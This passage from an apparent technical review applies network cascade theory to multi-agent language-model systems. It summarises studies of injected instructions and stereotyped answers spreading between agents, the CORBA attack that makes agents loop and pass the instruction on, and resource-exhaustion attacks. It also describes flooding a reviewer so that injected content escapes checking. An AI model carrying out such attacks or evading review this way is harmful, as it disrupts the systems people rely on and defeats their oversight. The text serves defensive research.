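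Content can't spread widely if the network has so few edges that it is split into disconnected pieces, or so many that hardly any agents are vulnerable to a single neighbour. In Watts's simulations with φ = 0.18, large cascades occurred when agents had between about one and six neighbours on average. Near the upper limit, only one of 1,000 random shocks caused a large cascade, but that cascade spread through the whole network. A dense agent system near this limit could pass hundreds of injection tests before one injection spread to every agent.

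In a one-way pipeline where each stage reads only its predecessor, the threshold offers no protection, because a corrupted predecessor is the next stage's only source. If each of seven stages reads all the earlier ones, the outcome depends on where the content enters. At φ = 0.3, content planted at any of the first three stages reaches the end, but content planted at stage four spreads no further because it is only a quarter of what stage five reads. The extra edges can therefore stop an injection here, whereas they helped the attacker under single-contact contagion.

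### When clean neighbours count

This protection assumes that clean neighbours count against adoption. As Centola and Macy point out, a fractional threshold gives influence to agents that have not adopted the content, whereas a threshold set as a fixed number ignores them. If an agent adopts the content whenever two of its sources are corrupted, however many clean ones it has, density becomes dangerous again. Two corrupted agents then convert the entire seven-agent mesh, but two corrupted leaves in the star convert only the hub, because every other leaf has just one source.

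In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) tested which rule a model follows. They had mistral:7b, a small open model, play a social-media user who wants engagement. They told it how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post and asked whether it would share the post too, repeating the question 200 times for each combination of accounts followed and accounts sharing. Neither rule fitted the model's answers. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared the post, the model shared it at most 1 percent of the time. When the same proportion, 20 of 100, had shared it, the model did so between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post.

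An agent with 20 contacts had an even chance of sharing a message when about six or seven of them had shared it. An agent with 50 contacts needed 9 to 15 sharers, and one with 152 needed 12 to 18. Additional clean contacts therefore still protect an agent, but less than in Watts's model, where the number of sharers needed is a fixed fraction of all contacts.

The same measurements are evidence against single-contact contagion. If two sharers produce a 1 percent chance and every sharer acts independently, twenty sharers produce at most about 10 percent. The lowest measured figure with twenty sharers was about 20 percent, even when 80 other contacts did not share.

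A model's threshold for sharing a post depends on the post's content, which mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of three contacts had shared a post, the model shared it 82 percent of the time if it was about gun ownership and at most 23 percent for each of the other three posts. In a network of 1,000 agents with an average of two contacts each, the gun post spread from 1.6 percent of agents to 73 percent, while the reach of the other posts grew gradually as the researchers raised the percentage of agents that started with them.

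Whether an agent adopts a message also depends on who sends it and on the agent's standing instructions. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, asked Qwen2.5-3B whether it accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston. They varied how many of its ten peers had accepted the forecast and said the others had not weighed in. The chance of adoption followed an S-shaped curve as the number of accepting peers rose. For a plausible forecast, it passed 50 percent with three peers described as experts, but took 9.4 described as unreliable (interpolated between whole numbers). Agents with a credulous persona adopted even implausible forecasts from one peer, while agents with a sceptical persona never adopted any. A sentence in the system prompt can thus determine whether an agent adopts a claim from one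 peer, only from several, or not at all.

They then connected 30 such agents. Beliefs spread to 67 percent of agents in clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours tend to be connected to each other, and to 43 percent in random networks with the same number of edges. Centola and Macy had predicted this pattern. A complex contagion needs more than one source to spread, and a cluster can supply several, while a single long-distance edge supplies only one. By the same logic, a liaison agent between two group chats can spread an instruction that agents adopt after one contact, but not a claim that they adopt only after hearing it from two sources.

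Instructions can still cross that barrier if agents sometimes adopt them from one source by chance. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) found that long-distance edges then speed up the spread. Language models answer with some randomness, so having only one edge between groups does not reliably stop an instruction from spreading. The 30-agent simulation also scaled every neighbourhood to a count out of ten, so it treated one of two neighbours the same as five of ten. Baumann and Starnini's measurements suggest that agents respond differently to those two situations.

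Once the agents had agreed, they stayed in agreement even after Banerjee and Moghaddas removed the permanent believers that had started the spread. A false belief may therefore persist after its source is removed.

### Replaced answers in five networks

*Corrupting Ties*, a November 2026 study by Chataigner and colleagues, compares agents that read one source with agents that read several. In three separate tasks, five copies of a model used short profiles to predict whether someone earned over $50,000, would reoffend within two years or would return to hospital within 30 days. Each task had 1,000 profiles, balanced by gender and correct answer. The researchers replaced chosen agents' answers with "true" for every man and "false" for every woman, plus a stereotyped justification.

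Decision divergence is the share of profiles on which an agent's decision differs between the runs with and without the replacement. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, one of the more easily influenced models, averaged over the three tasks:

| Topology | Replaced answers | Decision divergence |
| - | - | - |
| Fully connected | four agents | 12% across agents |
| Mesh, three sources per agent | four agents | 10% across agents |
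| Star | centre | 27% at the leaves, 22% at the centre later |
| Star | one to three leaves | almost none at the centre |
| Star | all four leaves | 13.5% at the centre |
| Chain | first agent | 25% at the second |
| Chain | second agent | 32% at the third |
| Cycle | fourth agent | 28% in the first agent's final answer |
| Cycle | fifth agent | 14% in the first agent's final answer |

In the fully connected network and the mesh, divergence stayed low when the researchers replaced one to three answers. But the maximum possible divergence is lower than it seems, because an agent that always answered correctly would already give the stereotyped answer on half the balanced profiles. Adopting that answer every time would change only its responses to the other half.

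The star is the clearest test of the two models. One, two or three corrupted leaves had almost no effect on the centre, but four had a clear effect, which looks like a high threshold. If messages acted independently, one corrupted leaf should move the centre about as often as a corrupted agent moves its successor in the chain, and three leaves should move it considerably more often.

The centre's resistance probably came partly from its own first answer, which it could still see. In the cycle, the first agent also saw its earlier answer when it decided again, yet one corrupted neighbour still changed 14 percent of its decisions, so the clean leaves seem to have helped the centre too. But their answers were not independent, because each leaf had read the centre's first answer before giving its own.

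In the chain, replacing an answer closer to the end generally changed more of the decisions that followed. For Gemma-4-26B-A4B, average divergence rose from 17 percent when the first agent's answer was replaced to 30 percent when the fourth's was. The cycle did not follow this pattern. Replacing the fifth agent's answer had half the effect of replacing the fourth's, even though the fifth agent speaks directly to the first. The researchers suggest that the first agent resisted the stereotype when it was explicit but missed it after the fifth agent had paraphrased it. Neither kind of contagion model accounts for this, because both treat a message as unchanged no matter how many agents retell it.

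The models also differed in what they did with the replaced answers. The researchers compared how often decisions changed with how often the changes followed the stereotype, and found four patterns:

- Insensitive: Gemma-4-26B-A4B hardly changed its decisions in the fully connected network and the mesh.
- Sensitive but undirected: Gemma-4-12B changed many decisions in the chain and cycle, with no overall movement towards the stereotype.
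- Bias-adopting: Qwen3-8B changed many decisions and moved towards the stereotype.
- Bias-counteracting: Gemma-4-26B-A4B changed many decisions in the chain and cycle but moved away from the stereotype.

As a control, the researchers injected random answers instead of stereotyped ones into Qwen3-8B's networks. Many decisions still changed, but they shifted little towards the stereotype, so divergence alone can't show that a bias has spread. Some models' decisions also differed between ordinary runs without any injection, on up to 39 percent of the hospital profiles. For those models, only divergence above that level is informative.

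Reading the agents' explanations wouldn't settle the matter either. Qwen3-8B sometimes rejected gender as a reason but still reversed its decision, calling a woman's education or capital gains insufficient after previously accepting the same evidence. A monitor that searches for the injected wording would miss these cases.

### What a majority vote absorbs

The fully connected network and the mesh reached their final decision by majority vote, which can hide changes in individual agents' decisions. With four answers replaced in the mesh's second round, agents running Qwen3-8B changed 10 percent of their decisions on average, but the system as a whole changed only 5 percent of its final decisions.

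A vote among independent agents would have absorbed much more. If five agents start out unanimous and each changes its answer with probability $q$, the majority changes with probability

$$10q^3(1-q)^2+5q^4(1-q)+q^5.$$

At $q=0.1$ this is 0.9 percent. The measured 5 percent suggests either that agents changed their minds on the same difficult profiles or that many votes were already split three to two, so one change was enough to change the outcome. Copies of one model that have read the same injected answer are a poor approximation of independent voters.

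The damping also makes topologies harder to compare. One agent made the final decision in the star, chain and cycle, so part of the dense networks' advantage at the system level comes from the voting rule. The voting rule doesn't explain the low divergence of individual agents, which the researchers measured before the vote.

### A threshold written into the software

Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, studied how groups of seven agents judged 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated true or false. The researchers connected the agents in a star, a tree with the same three levels as the seven-agent example, rings with two to five neighbours per agent, and a complete graph. They planted no false answers, so the errors came from the models themselves. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all far less capable than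 current ones.

Each agent gave a verdict $y$ (0 for true, 1 for false) and a confidence $p$. Software then combined these with its neighbours' answers:

$$s_i=\frac{\alpha p_i y_i+(1-\alpha)\sum_j p_j y_j}{\alpha p_i+(1-\alpha)\sum_j p_j}.$$

The agent's verdict became "false" if $s_i$ was at least 0.5. The parameter α sets the weight of the agent's own opinion, which Watts's rule leaves out. At α = 0.75 and equal confidence, that opinion counts as much as three neighbours. An agent with only two neighbours therefore can't be outvoted, while an agent that considers a claim true and has six neighbours switches to "false" once five of them disagree.

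At this setting, increasing the number of neighbours from two to six raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 79 to 85 percent and shortened the time to unanimity from 5.1 to 3.4 rounds. Han and colleagues also found that groups with more connections and less self-reliance made more high-confidence errors. More neighbours help when most of the group starts out right, but they also make it easier for a wrong majority to persuade the rest.

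In the star, the hub's accuracy with GPT-4o was 69 percent at α = 0, 82 percent at 0.75 and 77 percent at 1. It was most accurate when it gave its own view substantial weight while still taking the others' views into account. A more capable hub was also more accurate. With one branch of GPT-4o workers and one of GPT-3.5 workers, a GPT-4o hub was right 82 percent of the time and a GPT-3.5 hub 77 percent.

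The researchers built the threshold into the software, so these results can't show that the models themselves follow one. The setting α = 1 is more informative because the formula then gives the neighbours no weight. GPT-4o groups still converged, in 5.0 rounds with two neighbours and 2.9 with six. The agents read their neighbours' reports before answering, so they evidently conformed without the formula's influence.

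### Obeyed instructions and disputed judgements

These experiments all concern judgements on which other agents can disagree, but the other messages an agent receives often don't contradict an injected instruction. If one message tells an agent to forward a file and five others discuss the budget, those five are not evidence against forwarding it. The clean messages then do little to protect the agent, and the natural model is single-contact contagion, in which the threshold for adoption is one source.

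Existing results fit this distinction, though indirectly. In Xie and colleagues' five-agent mesh, one corrupted source supplies a quarter of what an agent reads, so a threshold of 0.3 would have stopped their meaningless codeword, but it reached 98 percent coverage. In the fully connected network of *Corrupting Ties*, even replacing three of five answers changed few decisions. The two studies used different models and measures, so the comparison is uncontrolled and only suggestive. Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion also fits the distinction, because an injection's success there depended on whether the text resembled a user's message, with no other agents involved.

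Distinguishing contested from uncontested content may be more useful. Xie and colleagues' outdated notice was a factual claim, yet it reached every agent in five of six frameworks. The agents had no competing account of where the data source had gone. But an injected order to approve a payment becomes a disputed judgement if two other agents have just reported that the invoice is forged.

A direct test would give an agent one corrupted message and a growing number of clean ones. Single-contact contagion predicts a constant rate of adoption, while a fractional threshold predicts a drop once the corrupted share falls below φ. Running the test once with clean messages that address the same question and once with clean messages about something else would show whether disagreement protects the agent or extra text distracts it. Comparing two copies of the corrupted message from one agent with one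 copy from each of two agents would separate the effect of repeated exposure from that of apparent confirmation.

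## Overload and the redistribution of work

When an agent stops working, its unfinished tasks may overload the agents that take them over. Physicists developed models of this kind of cascade for power grids and the internet.

### Traffic that takes another route

In *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (2002), Motter and Lai assumed that every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic per time step along the shortest path between them. A node's load is the number of shortest paths that pass through it, and its capacity is

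$$C_j=(1+\alpha)L_j,$$

where $L_j$ is the load before anything fails and the tolerance α is the spare capacity as a fraction of that load. The cascade begins when one node fails. Its traffic moves to the next-shortest routes, which raises the load on other nodes. Every node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails too, the traffic moves again, and the process repeats until no node is overloaded.

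A ring of seven agents shows this. If only paths between other agents count, as in the review *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007), each agent carries three paths: one between its two neighbours and two between agents three steps apart. With α = 0.5, its capacity is 4.5. Removing one agent leaves the other six in a chain, with loads of 0, 4, 6, 6, 4 and 0. The two middle agents fail, which leaves two separate pairs. Preventing these failures would require α = 1, or twice the capacity needed in normal operation.

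The two agents that fail are the ones farthest from the original failure, while its immediate neighbours carry nothing. Artime, Grassia and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and resilience of complex networks*, point out that overloads in this model need not occur near the previous failure. Contagion, by contrast, can only move along an edge.

The result depends on how one counts traffic. In a later paper, *Cascade control and defense in complex networks*, Motter counted traffic in both directions and included the sender and receiver of each packet. By that count, each agent in the ring carries 18 and has a capacity of 27. After the failure, the middle of the chain carries 22, so nothing else fails. This count seems more natural for agents, because writing and reading messages uses tokens, as relaying them does.

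A rerouting cascade can't occur in any of the four seven-agent graphs described earlier, under either count. In the star, the tree and the chain, only one route connects any two agents, so a failure can cut traffic off but can't divert it. When the star's hub fails, the leaves are isolated but not overloaded. When the tree's root fails, two groups of three remain. In the full mesh, every pair has its own edge, so no agent carries another's traffic. Rerouting can cause a cascade only in a graph that has loops, but too few to spread the diverted traffic thinly.

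Motter and Lai's main finding was that uneven load makes networks vulnerable to cascades. In simulated networks of 5,000 nodes with three links each, no cascade occurred even at α = 0.05. In networks with a few heavily loaded hubs, losing one hub at α = 0.2 affected more than 60 percent of the nodes. The ring breaks despite its perfectly even load because it has only one alternative route.

### Work that passes to neighbours

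In another family of models, load is work that each node holds. In *Instability of scale-free networks under node-breaking avalanches* (Moreno, Gómez and Pacheco), each failed node divides its load equally among its working neighbours. *TANGCO* (Irsoy, Akoglu and Yagan, 2026) uses the same rule, but spreads the load over all surviving nodes if the failed node has no working neighbours.

Each of the seven agents starts with one unit of work and a capacity of 1.5, and a failed agent's work is split equally among its neighbours. If an agent in the full mesh fails, the other six each carry 1.17 units, well within their capacity. The star's six leaves carry the same load if the hub fails, although they can no longer reach each other. Losing a leaf can do more damage than losing the hub under this rule, because the hub is the leaf's only neighbour and has to take the whole unit. That raises the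 hub's load to 2, so it fails too. Its two units then go to the five remaining leaves, which carry 1.4 each and just survive. With a capacity of 1.3, they would all have failed.

The table compares the two rules at 50 percent spare capacity, counting only paths between other agents for rerouting.

| First failure | Rerouting | Neighbour sharing |
| - | - | - |
| Star, hub | no overload | no overload |
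| Star, leaf | no overload | hub fails |
| Chain, end agent | no overload | all fail |
| Tree, worker | no overload | all fail |
| Ring, any agent | two more fail | no overload |
| Full mesh, any agent | no overload | no overload |

So "overload" alone doesn't give a ranking of topologies. One has to know what happens to the work of an agent that fails.

In many agent systems, neither rule is quite right. When a worker fails, its supervisor usually gives the job to another worker rather than doing it itself. The work then moves between two leaves with no edge between them in the communication graph, so predicting overload requires a second graph that shows which agents can take over each other's work. If the star's five remaining workers can split the job evenly, each takes on only a fifth of a unit.

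Splitting a job may not be possible. A bug fix does not divide neatly into five parts, and if the whole job goes to one worker, that worker's load reaches 2 and it fails. The mesh looked safest, but with indivisible jobs and a capacity of 1.5, it also collapses completely unless somebody drops a job or lets it wait.

In large networks, sharing load with neighbours can cause sudden collapse. Moreno and colleagues gradually raised the load on networks of 100,000 nodes with different breaking points. The networks stayed almost intact up to a critical load, at which the largest connected group shrank to nearly nothing. When the breaking points were more alike, the networks withstood a higher load but gave less warning of collapse. Agents that are copies of one model with the same limits would resemble these more uniform networks. Kim, Kim and Jeong, in *Universality Class of Fiber Bundle Model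 on Complex Networks*, found that near the critical point, sharing load with neighbours behaves like sharing it with every surviving node, at least on random, small-world and scale-free networks. The exact pattern of connections may therefore matter less in very large systems than in a team of seven.

### Where to put the spare capacity

Recent theory has moved from predicting these cascades to preventing them. Pratap and Hans (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Redistribution Control for Mitigation of Cascading Failures in Networks*, worked out when the survivors can absorb all the work of several nodes that fail together. Let $x_i$ be the load of failed node $i$ and $r_j$ the spare capacity of survivor $j$. If no survivor is already overloaded, then the survivors can absorb everything exactly when

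$$\sum_{i\in U}x_i\le\sum_{j\in N(U)}r_j$$

for every group $U$ of failed nodes, where $N(U)$ is the set of survivors next to at least one node in the group. In the seven-agent mesh with capacity 1.5, two failures release 2 units and the five survivors have room for 2.5. Three failures release 3 units and the survivors have room for only 2. In the star, one failed leaf releases 1 unit and the hub has room for half, so half a unit has to go undone.

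Dropping that half unit saves the hub, whereas the ordinary sharing rule makes the hub take everything and fail. Pratap and Hans's method first minimises the undone work and then evens out the load on the surviving nodes. In their simulations it prevented every secondary failure, which simpler sharing rules did not, though on hub-heavy networks this reduced the amount of work served. For an agent system, the equivalent would be a hub that can refuse work. Motter found a similar benefit in networks that reroute load. After the most heavily loaded 0.1 percent of nodes failed, switching off lightly loaded nodes kept about 60 percent of the network connected, compared with 6 percent otherwise.

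The placement of spare capacity also matters a great deal. The seven-agent star needs two units of spare capacity to survive any single failure if the hub has one unit and each leaf has a sixth of a unit. Spreading the capacity evenly would take seven units, because every agent would need as much as the hub. For larger networks with neighbour sharing, Irsoy and colleagues report that no optimal allocation is known. They trained a neural network to choose an allocation, and it beat the best of four hand-designed rules in all 450 synthetic cases and in 40 of 45 cases on real networks. But they optimised for random failures, and an attacker would not choose targets at random.

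*Overload-Based Cascades in Multiplex Flow Networks with Partial Functionality* (İrsoy and Yağan, 2026) models nodes that perform two tasks with the same resources and can fail at one while continuing the other. An agent that has run out of search calls but can still write code is in roughly this position. In the model, systems survive more often than when nodes can only fail completely, partly because failing at one task frees capacity for the other. As a result, a larger initial attack sometimes leaves more nodes working at a given task.

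### Does an agent carry load in this sense?

An agent's load could be the tokens it processes, the length of its context, its queue of tasks or the number of outputs waiting for its review. The number of shortest paths through an agent is a poor substitute for any of these. *Towards Traffic Modelling of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measured the rate at which prompt tokens reached the model server when four subagents worked together. It was 237 tokens per second when they took turns, 318 in a star and 1,052 in a full mesh. Motter and Lai's measure is zero for every agent in the mesh, because it counts only shortest paths between other nodes. Neighbour sharing is more flexible because its load can be any quantity an agent holds.

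The token measurements also point to a bottleneck that the communication graph doesn't show. If all the agents call the same model server and it saturates, they all slow down, even if none has passed any work to another.

Agents have some hard limits, such as context windows, rate limits and spending caps, but below those limits quality tends to decline gradually. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models error as rising gradually with accumulated context, so a fresh agent can do better than one that has been working for a long time. It cites tests in which the performance of eighteen production models declined as inputs grew longer, though not uniformly across tasks and models. Quality can also drop more sharply. *OrchBench* (2026) had models plan how to divide up large sets of interdependent tasks and scored how well the plans covered the transfers of information between agents. Coverage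 for Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 0.98 with 500 tasks to 0.44 with 1,000. The model still produced a plan for the larger set, so the overload spread errors downstream instead of moving work to other agents.

An injected agent usually keeps working too. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes an attack through tool responses that made agents use far more resources while still completing most of their tasks correctly. The monitors it tested rarely flagged the attack. No agent appears to have failed, so the rest of the system has no work to redistribute.

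Load redistribution is the wrong model for the spread of instructions, mainly because these models conserve load, whereas text is copied. When a hub with one unit of work fails, each of its six leaves receives a sixth of a unit. When a hub sends out an injected instruction, each leaf receives the whole instruction and the hub still has it. Adding neighbours therefore reduces the work each one receives but increases the number of copies of an instruction, which is why the full mesh does well under neighbour sharing and badly under the epidemic threshold.

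It is a more plausible model for the tasks that agents hand to one another, and the uneven load that concerned Motter and Lai seems to arise in agent systems. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) found that a small group of agents does much of the reasoning work, and that this concentration increases with system size. Good routing can have the same effect. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DEALS*, built a system in which agents with backlogs forward tasks to less busy or more capable neighbours. In a group of three different small models, giving high priority to capability raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 44 to 74 percent, and one agent produced about 99 percent of the final answers. This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves the group vulnerable if that agent fails.

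### Measurements of reassigned work

Experiments have measured parts of this process. In *DEALS*, each agent can work on nine tasks at once and further tasks wait in a queue, so an overloaded agent causes delay but doesn't fail. Huang and colleagues did not test what happens when an agent drops out. They also connected every agent to every other, so their results can't be used to compare topologies.

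Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues came closer to testing re-delegation in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026). They gave teams of up to five agents coding projects with twenty subtasks each. Some teams had fixed assignments. In others, the agents claimed subtasks themselves, so a fast agent could pick up work that a slow one hadn't finished. The median gap between the slowest agent and the average of the others was 2.64 seconds with fixed assignments and 1.42 seconds when agents chose, so reassigning work relieved a bottleneck here rather than creating one.

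The self-organising teams sent more messages, overwrote each other's files and had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for the teams with fixed assignments. Their median speed was 0.88 times that of a single agent, against 1.36 times with fixed assignments. Neither cascade model includes the load that coordination adds. If an agent failed, the remaining agents would have to do its work and also use tokens to agree on how to divide it.

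Topology may also affect recovery. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the MAS-FIRE experiment injected faults into three kinds of agent system, and those with feedback loops neutralised more than 40 percent of the faults that defeated a linear pipeline. A loop lets the system redo bad work, but each retry adds load.

No published experiment appears to have shown a full overload cascade among language-model agents, in which one agent fails and others then fail from taking over its work. The evidence comes from models of such cascades and from other kinds of infrastructure. An experiment would not be hard to run. It would stop one agent partway through a job, let the system reassign its work, and vary how much spare budget the other agents have.

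### Attacks that block agents or exhaust them

The attack that looks most like an overload cascade is CORBA, short for Contagious Recursive Blocking Attacks. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CORBA*, injected an instruction that made an agent repeat a useless response indefinitely and pass the instruction to its neighbours. They started from a randomly chosen agent and measured the share of agents that became blocked and the number of turns until that share peaked. These are averages over four models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all now old:

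| Topology | Agents blocked | Turns to peak |
| - | - | - |
| Star | 95% | 4.0 |
| Cycle | 91% | 4.9 |
| Chain | 83% | 6.0 |
| Tree | 80% | 5.8 |
| Random graph | 72% | 6.1 |

The timing suggests single-contact contagion. The percentages for individual models fit ten trials with six agents each. In a six-agent star, the farthest agent is on average 1.8 steps from a random starting point, compared with 3 in a cycle and 4 in a chain. In all three cases, the number of turns to the measured peak was about two more than this number of steps, as expected if the instruction moved outward one edge at a time. The experiment did not require any redistribution of work, because the agents were conversing freely and a blocked agent left no job for others to take over.

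Zhou and colleagues also tested groups in which every agent saw a shared history. On average across the same models and two frameworks, the attack blocked 80 percent of agents in groups of three but 61 percent in groups of ten. Under simple contagion, this share should not fall, because a larger group gives each agent more possible sources of infection. Perhaps the instruction is easier to ignore in a longer and more varied history, as with the codeword that Xie and colleagues tracked through a mesh. The time to peak is less informative in these groups because it was identical for all four models in both frameworks. It probably reflects the order in which agents spoke rather than how easily the models were blocked.

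Other attacks leave the agent running but make it waste resources. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) tested a defence against three of them: text that makes the context grow from turn to turn, oversized tool outputs, and false timeout errors that prompt an agent to retry. *Clawdrain* (2026) notes that there is little evidence from deployed systems about such attacks through third-party skills, which are reusable instructions that users install. This research mostly measures the effect on the attacked agent, not on its neighbours.

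That effect would probably matter most at a reviewer. Suppose a reviewer can check 12,000 tokens per round and six workers send it 2,000 each. If an attack triples one worker's output, the total rises to 16,000 and a quarter of it goes unchecked, unless the reviewer makes the other workers wait. An injected instruction from any of the six workers then has a better chance of getting through, even though the attack overloaded only the reviewer. Researchers already study attacks on the checking stage. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) cites a study from the same year on denial-of-service attacks against agents' guardrails, the filters meant to catch harmful inputs and actions.

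## Networks that depend on each other

An agent can fail because a service it relies on has stopped, even if the agent hasn't read a corrupted message or taken over anyone else's work. If that service also relies on agents, failures can spread back and forth between the two. Physicists developed a model of such cascades, motivated by power grids and their control networks.

### Failures that alternate between two networks

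In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009, published in *Nature* in 2010), Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues studied two networks, A and B, with equal numbers of nodes. Each node in A depends on one node in B, and that node depends on it in return. For example, a power station needs control signals, and the computers that send them need electricity.

*Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* (2025) defines the model's two kinds of link. Connectivity links join nodes within a network. Dependency links join nodes in different networks, and if either node fails, the other fails too, however well connected it still is within its own network.

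A node keeps working only if its partner in the other network works and the node itself belongs to its own network's giant component, a connected group that contains a sizeable share of all the nodes. Removing some nodes from network A makes their partners in network B fail. A also breaks into pieces, and the nodes outside its giant component fail along with their partners. B then breaks into different pieces, which disables more nodes in A, and failures alternate between the two networks until no more nodes fail.

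The way two interdependent networks are wired can determine whether they survive a failure. Suppose networks A and B each have nodes numbered 1 to 7, and a node fails if the node with the same number in the other network fails. Only the largest connected group in each network keeps working. A is a chain in the order 1-2-3-4-5-6-7, and B is a chain in the order 4-1-5-2-6-3-7. If node 3 fails, A splits into {1, 2} and {4, 5, 6, 7}, so nodes 1 and 2 fail too. Every link in B touches node 1, 2 or 3, so the other four nodes are now disconnected from each other in B, and the system collapses. If B had the same order as A, those four nodes would keep working.

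### Why the collapse is sudden

Take two large random networks in which nodes have $k$ links on average. Let $p$ be the fraction of nodes that survive the initial failure and $P$ the fraction still working at the end. A node has $kP$ working neighbours on average, and in a random network the chance that it has none is $e^{-kP}$. In a single network, a surviving node works if it has at least one working neighbour:

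$$P=p\left(1-e^{-kP}\right).$$

With two networks, it needs a working neighbour in each. The networks' wiring is independent, so the two probabilities multiply:

$$P=p\left(1-e^{-kP}\right)^2.$$

$P=0$ always satisfies both equations, so the system survives only if there is also a nonzero solution. When $P$ is small, the right-hand side of the first equation is about $pkP$, so a nonzero solution appears as soon as $pk$ exceeds 1, and it grows from zero. As $p$ falls, a single network therefore breaks down gradually, with $P$ reaching zero at $p=1/k$.

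In the second equation, the right-hand side is about $pk^2P^2$ when $P$ is small, which is much less than $P$. A very small working component therefore can't sustain itself. To find the smallest one that can, write $x=kP$ and rearrange:

$$pk=\frac{x}{(1-e^{-x})^2}.$$

The right-hand side is large when $x$ is very small or very large, and it reaches its minimum where $e^x=1+2x$, at $x\approx1.2564$ and $pk\approx2.4554$. Below $p=2.4554/k$ the only solution is $x=0$, so the working fraction drops from $1.2564/k$ to zero.

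With four links per node, a single network breaks down completely after losing 75 percent of its nodes, but the coupled pair collapses after losing 39 percent. Just before the collapse, 31 percent of the pair's nodes still work, compared with 54 percent in a single network with the same initial loss.

A cascade can seem to be stopping and then speed up again. If 40 percent of nodes fail, just over the threshold for collapse, Buldyrev and colleagues' equations predict that 53 percent will still be working after the first round, then 43, 39 and 36 percent. By the eighth round the loss has slowed to 1.4 percentage points. After that the losses grow, and no working nodes are left after the fifteenth round. Their simulations with 128,000 nodes showed a similar plateau near the threshold, after which some networks stabilised and others collapsed.

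Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), in *Robustness of a Network of Networks*, proved that for $n$ networks the exponent 2 becomes $n$. With four links per node, their formula gives:

| Networks that depend on each other | Initial loss at breakdown | Nodes working just before |
| - | - | - |
| 1 | 75% | almost none |
| 2 | 39% | 31% |
| 3 | 23% | 48% |
| 5 | 4% | 67% |

The threshold depends on how many networks there are, but not on whether their dependencies form a star, a chain or a larger tree. If the dependencies form a loop, however, and following them around it leads back to a random node instead of the starting one, the failure of a vanishingly small share of nodes can bring down nearly the whole system.

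For a given average number of links, a single network with a few hubs and many lightly connected nodes withstands random failures better than a more even network. Buldyrev and colleagues found the opposite for coupled networks, partly because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node that soon gets cut off. In an agent system, for example, a supervisor with twenty workers might rely on a login service with a single network connection. This reversal depends on pairing nodes at random. *Interdependent networks with correlated degrees of mutually dependent nodes* (2010) reports that when each node is paired with one that has the same number of links, a broader distribution of links makes the coupled system more robust.

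### Weaker coupling and useful coupling

Few real systems depend on each other at every node. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) varies the fraction of nodes in each of two networks, A and B, that depend on the other network. When every node in B depends on A and the networks have equal average degrees, the collapse is sudden if more than about 21 percent of A's nodes depend on B, and gradual if fewer do. With four links per node, B falls apart once A has lost 39 percent of its nodes under full mutual dependence, 54 percent at the 21 percent boundary, and 60 percent if none of A's nodes depend on B.

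Reducing the coupling doesn't always make the collapse gradual. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) found that pairs of square grids collapse suddenly at any level of coupling above zero. But according to Sharabi, Bashan and colleagues (2026), in *Percolation on interdependent one-dimensional long-range networks*, two grids break down gradually if each node depends on the one at the same position, and suddenly if the dependency links join random or distant nodes. They also note that physicists have built interdependent networks in the laboratory from disordered superconductors, so the effect is not purely theoretical.

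Some coupling can protect a network. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, modelled two random networks whose nodes pass load to their neighbours when they reach capacity, and gave some nodes a link to the other network. Increasing the share of nodes with such a link from 0.05 to 7.5 percent reduced the chance of a cascade affecting more than half of a network by 70 percent, because the other network absorbed some of the excess load. Adding many more links made large cascades more common again, because each link also let the other network send load back. Each link also raised the total load the system could hold, so the largest cascades across the two networks combined grew.

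Those links carry overflow, like links between two agent teams that take each other's surplus tasks. In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, a link instead makes one node fail when the other does. That assumption is severe even for power grids. Korkali and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, compared it with three models that include the physics of electricity. In those models, tighter coupling between the grid and its communication network reduced vulnerability in all but the most extreme case, where a communication failure immediately caused a grid failure.

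### What agents depend on

Agents rely on tools, credentials, memory stores and the model that generates their text. These are dependencies if an agent can't continue without them. A message channel is different because the agent reading it can ignore what arrives, and can often continue if nothing arrives.

Testers can find dependencies by stopping one component and watching the others, and can find channels by planting a harmless marker in a component's output and seeing where it turns up. A supervisor and a worker often have both kinds of link, because the worker can't start without an assignment and also reads its text.

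| Shared resource | If it stops | If an attacker corrupts it |
| - | - | - |
| Tool | agents that need it stall | its results can carry injected instructions |
| Credential | agents lose the access it gave | the attacker can act as any agent that uses it |
| Memory store | agents lose their saved context | planted text reaches agents that read it |
| Base model | every agent stops | every agent has the same fault |

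The interdependent-network model covers only the middle column. (The memory store's second role, as a hidden message channel, belongs with contagion.)

Most of these dependencies also run in one direction. Agents need the credential service, but the service normally runs without them, so an outage can stop the agents, but their failure doesn't make the outage worse. In *Looking Forward*, Xing and Lin (2025) describe agent systems as a stack of eleven layers, from hardware up to the agents. They expect failures to travel up more often than down because upper layers depend on lower ones. The feedback in Buldyrev and colleagues' model requires a lower layer to depend on a higher one as well. This would happen if an agent renewed the credentials it logs in with, or if a maintenance agent repaired the server it runs on.

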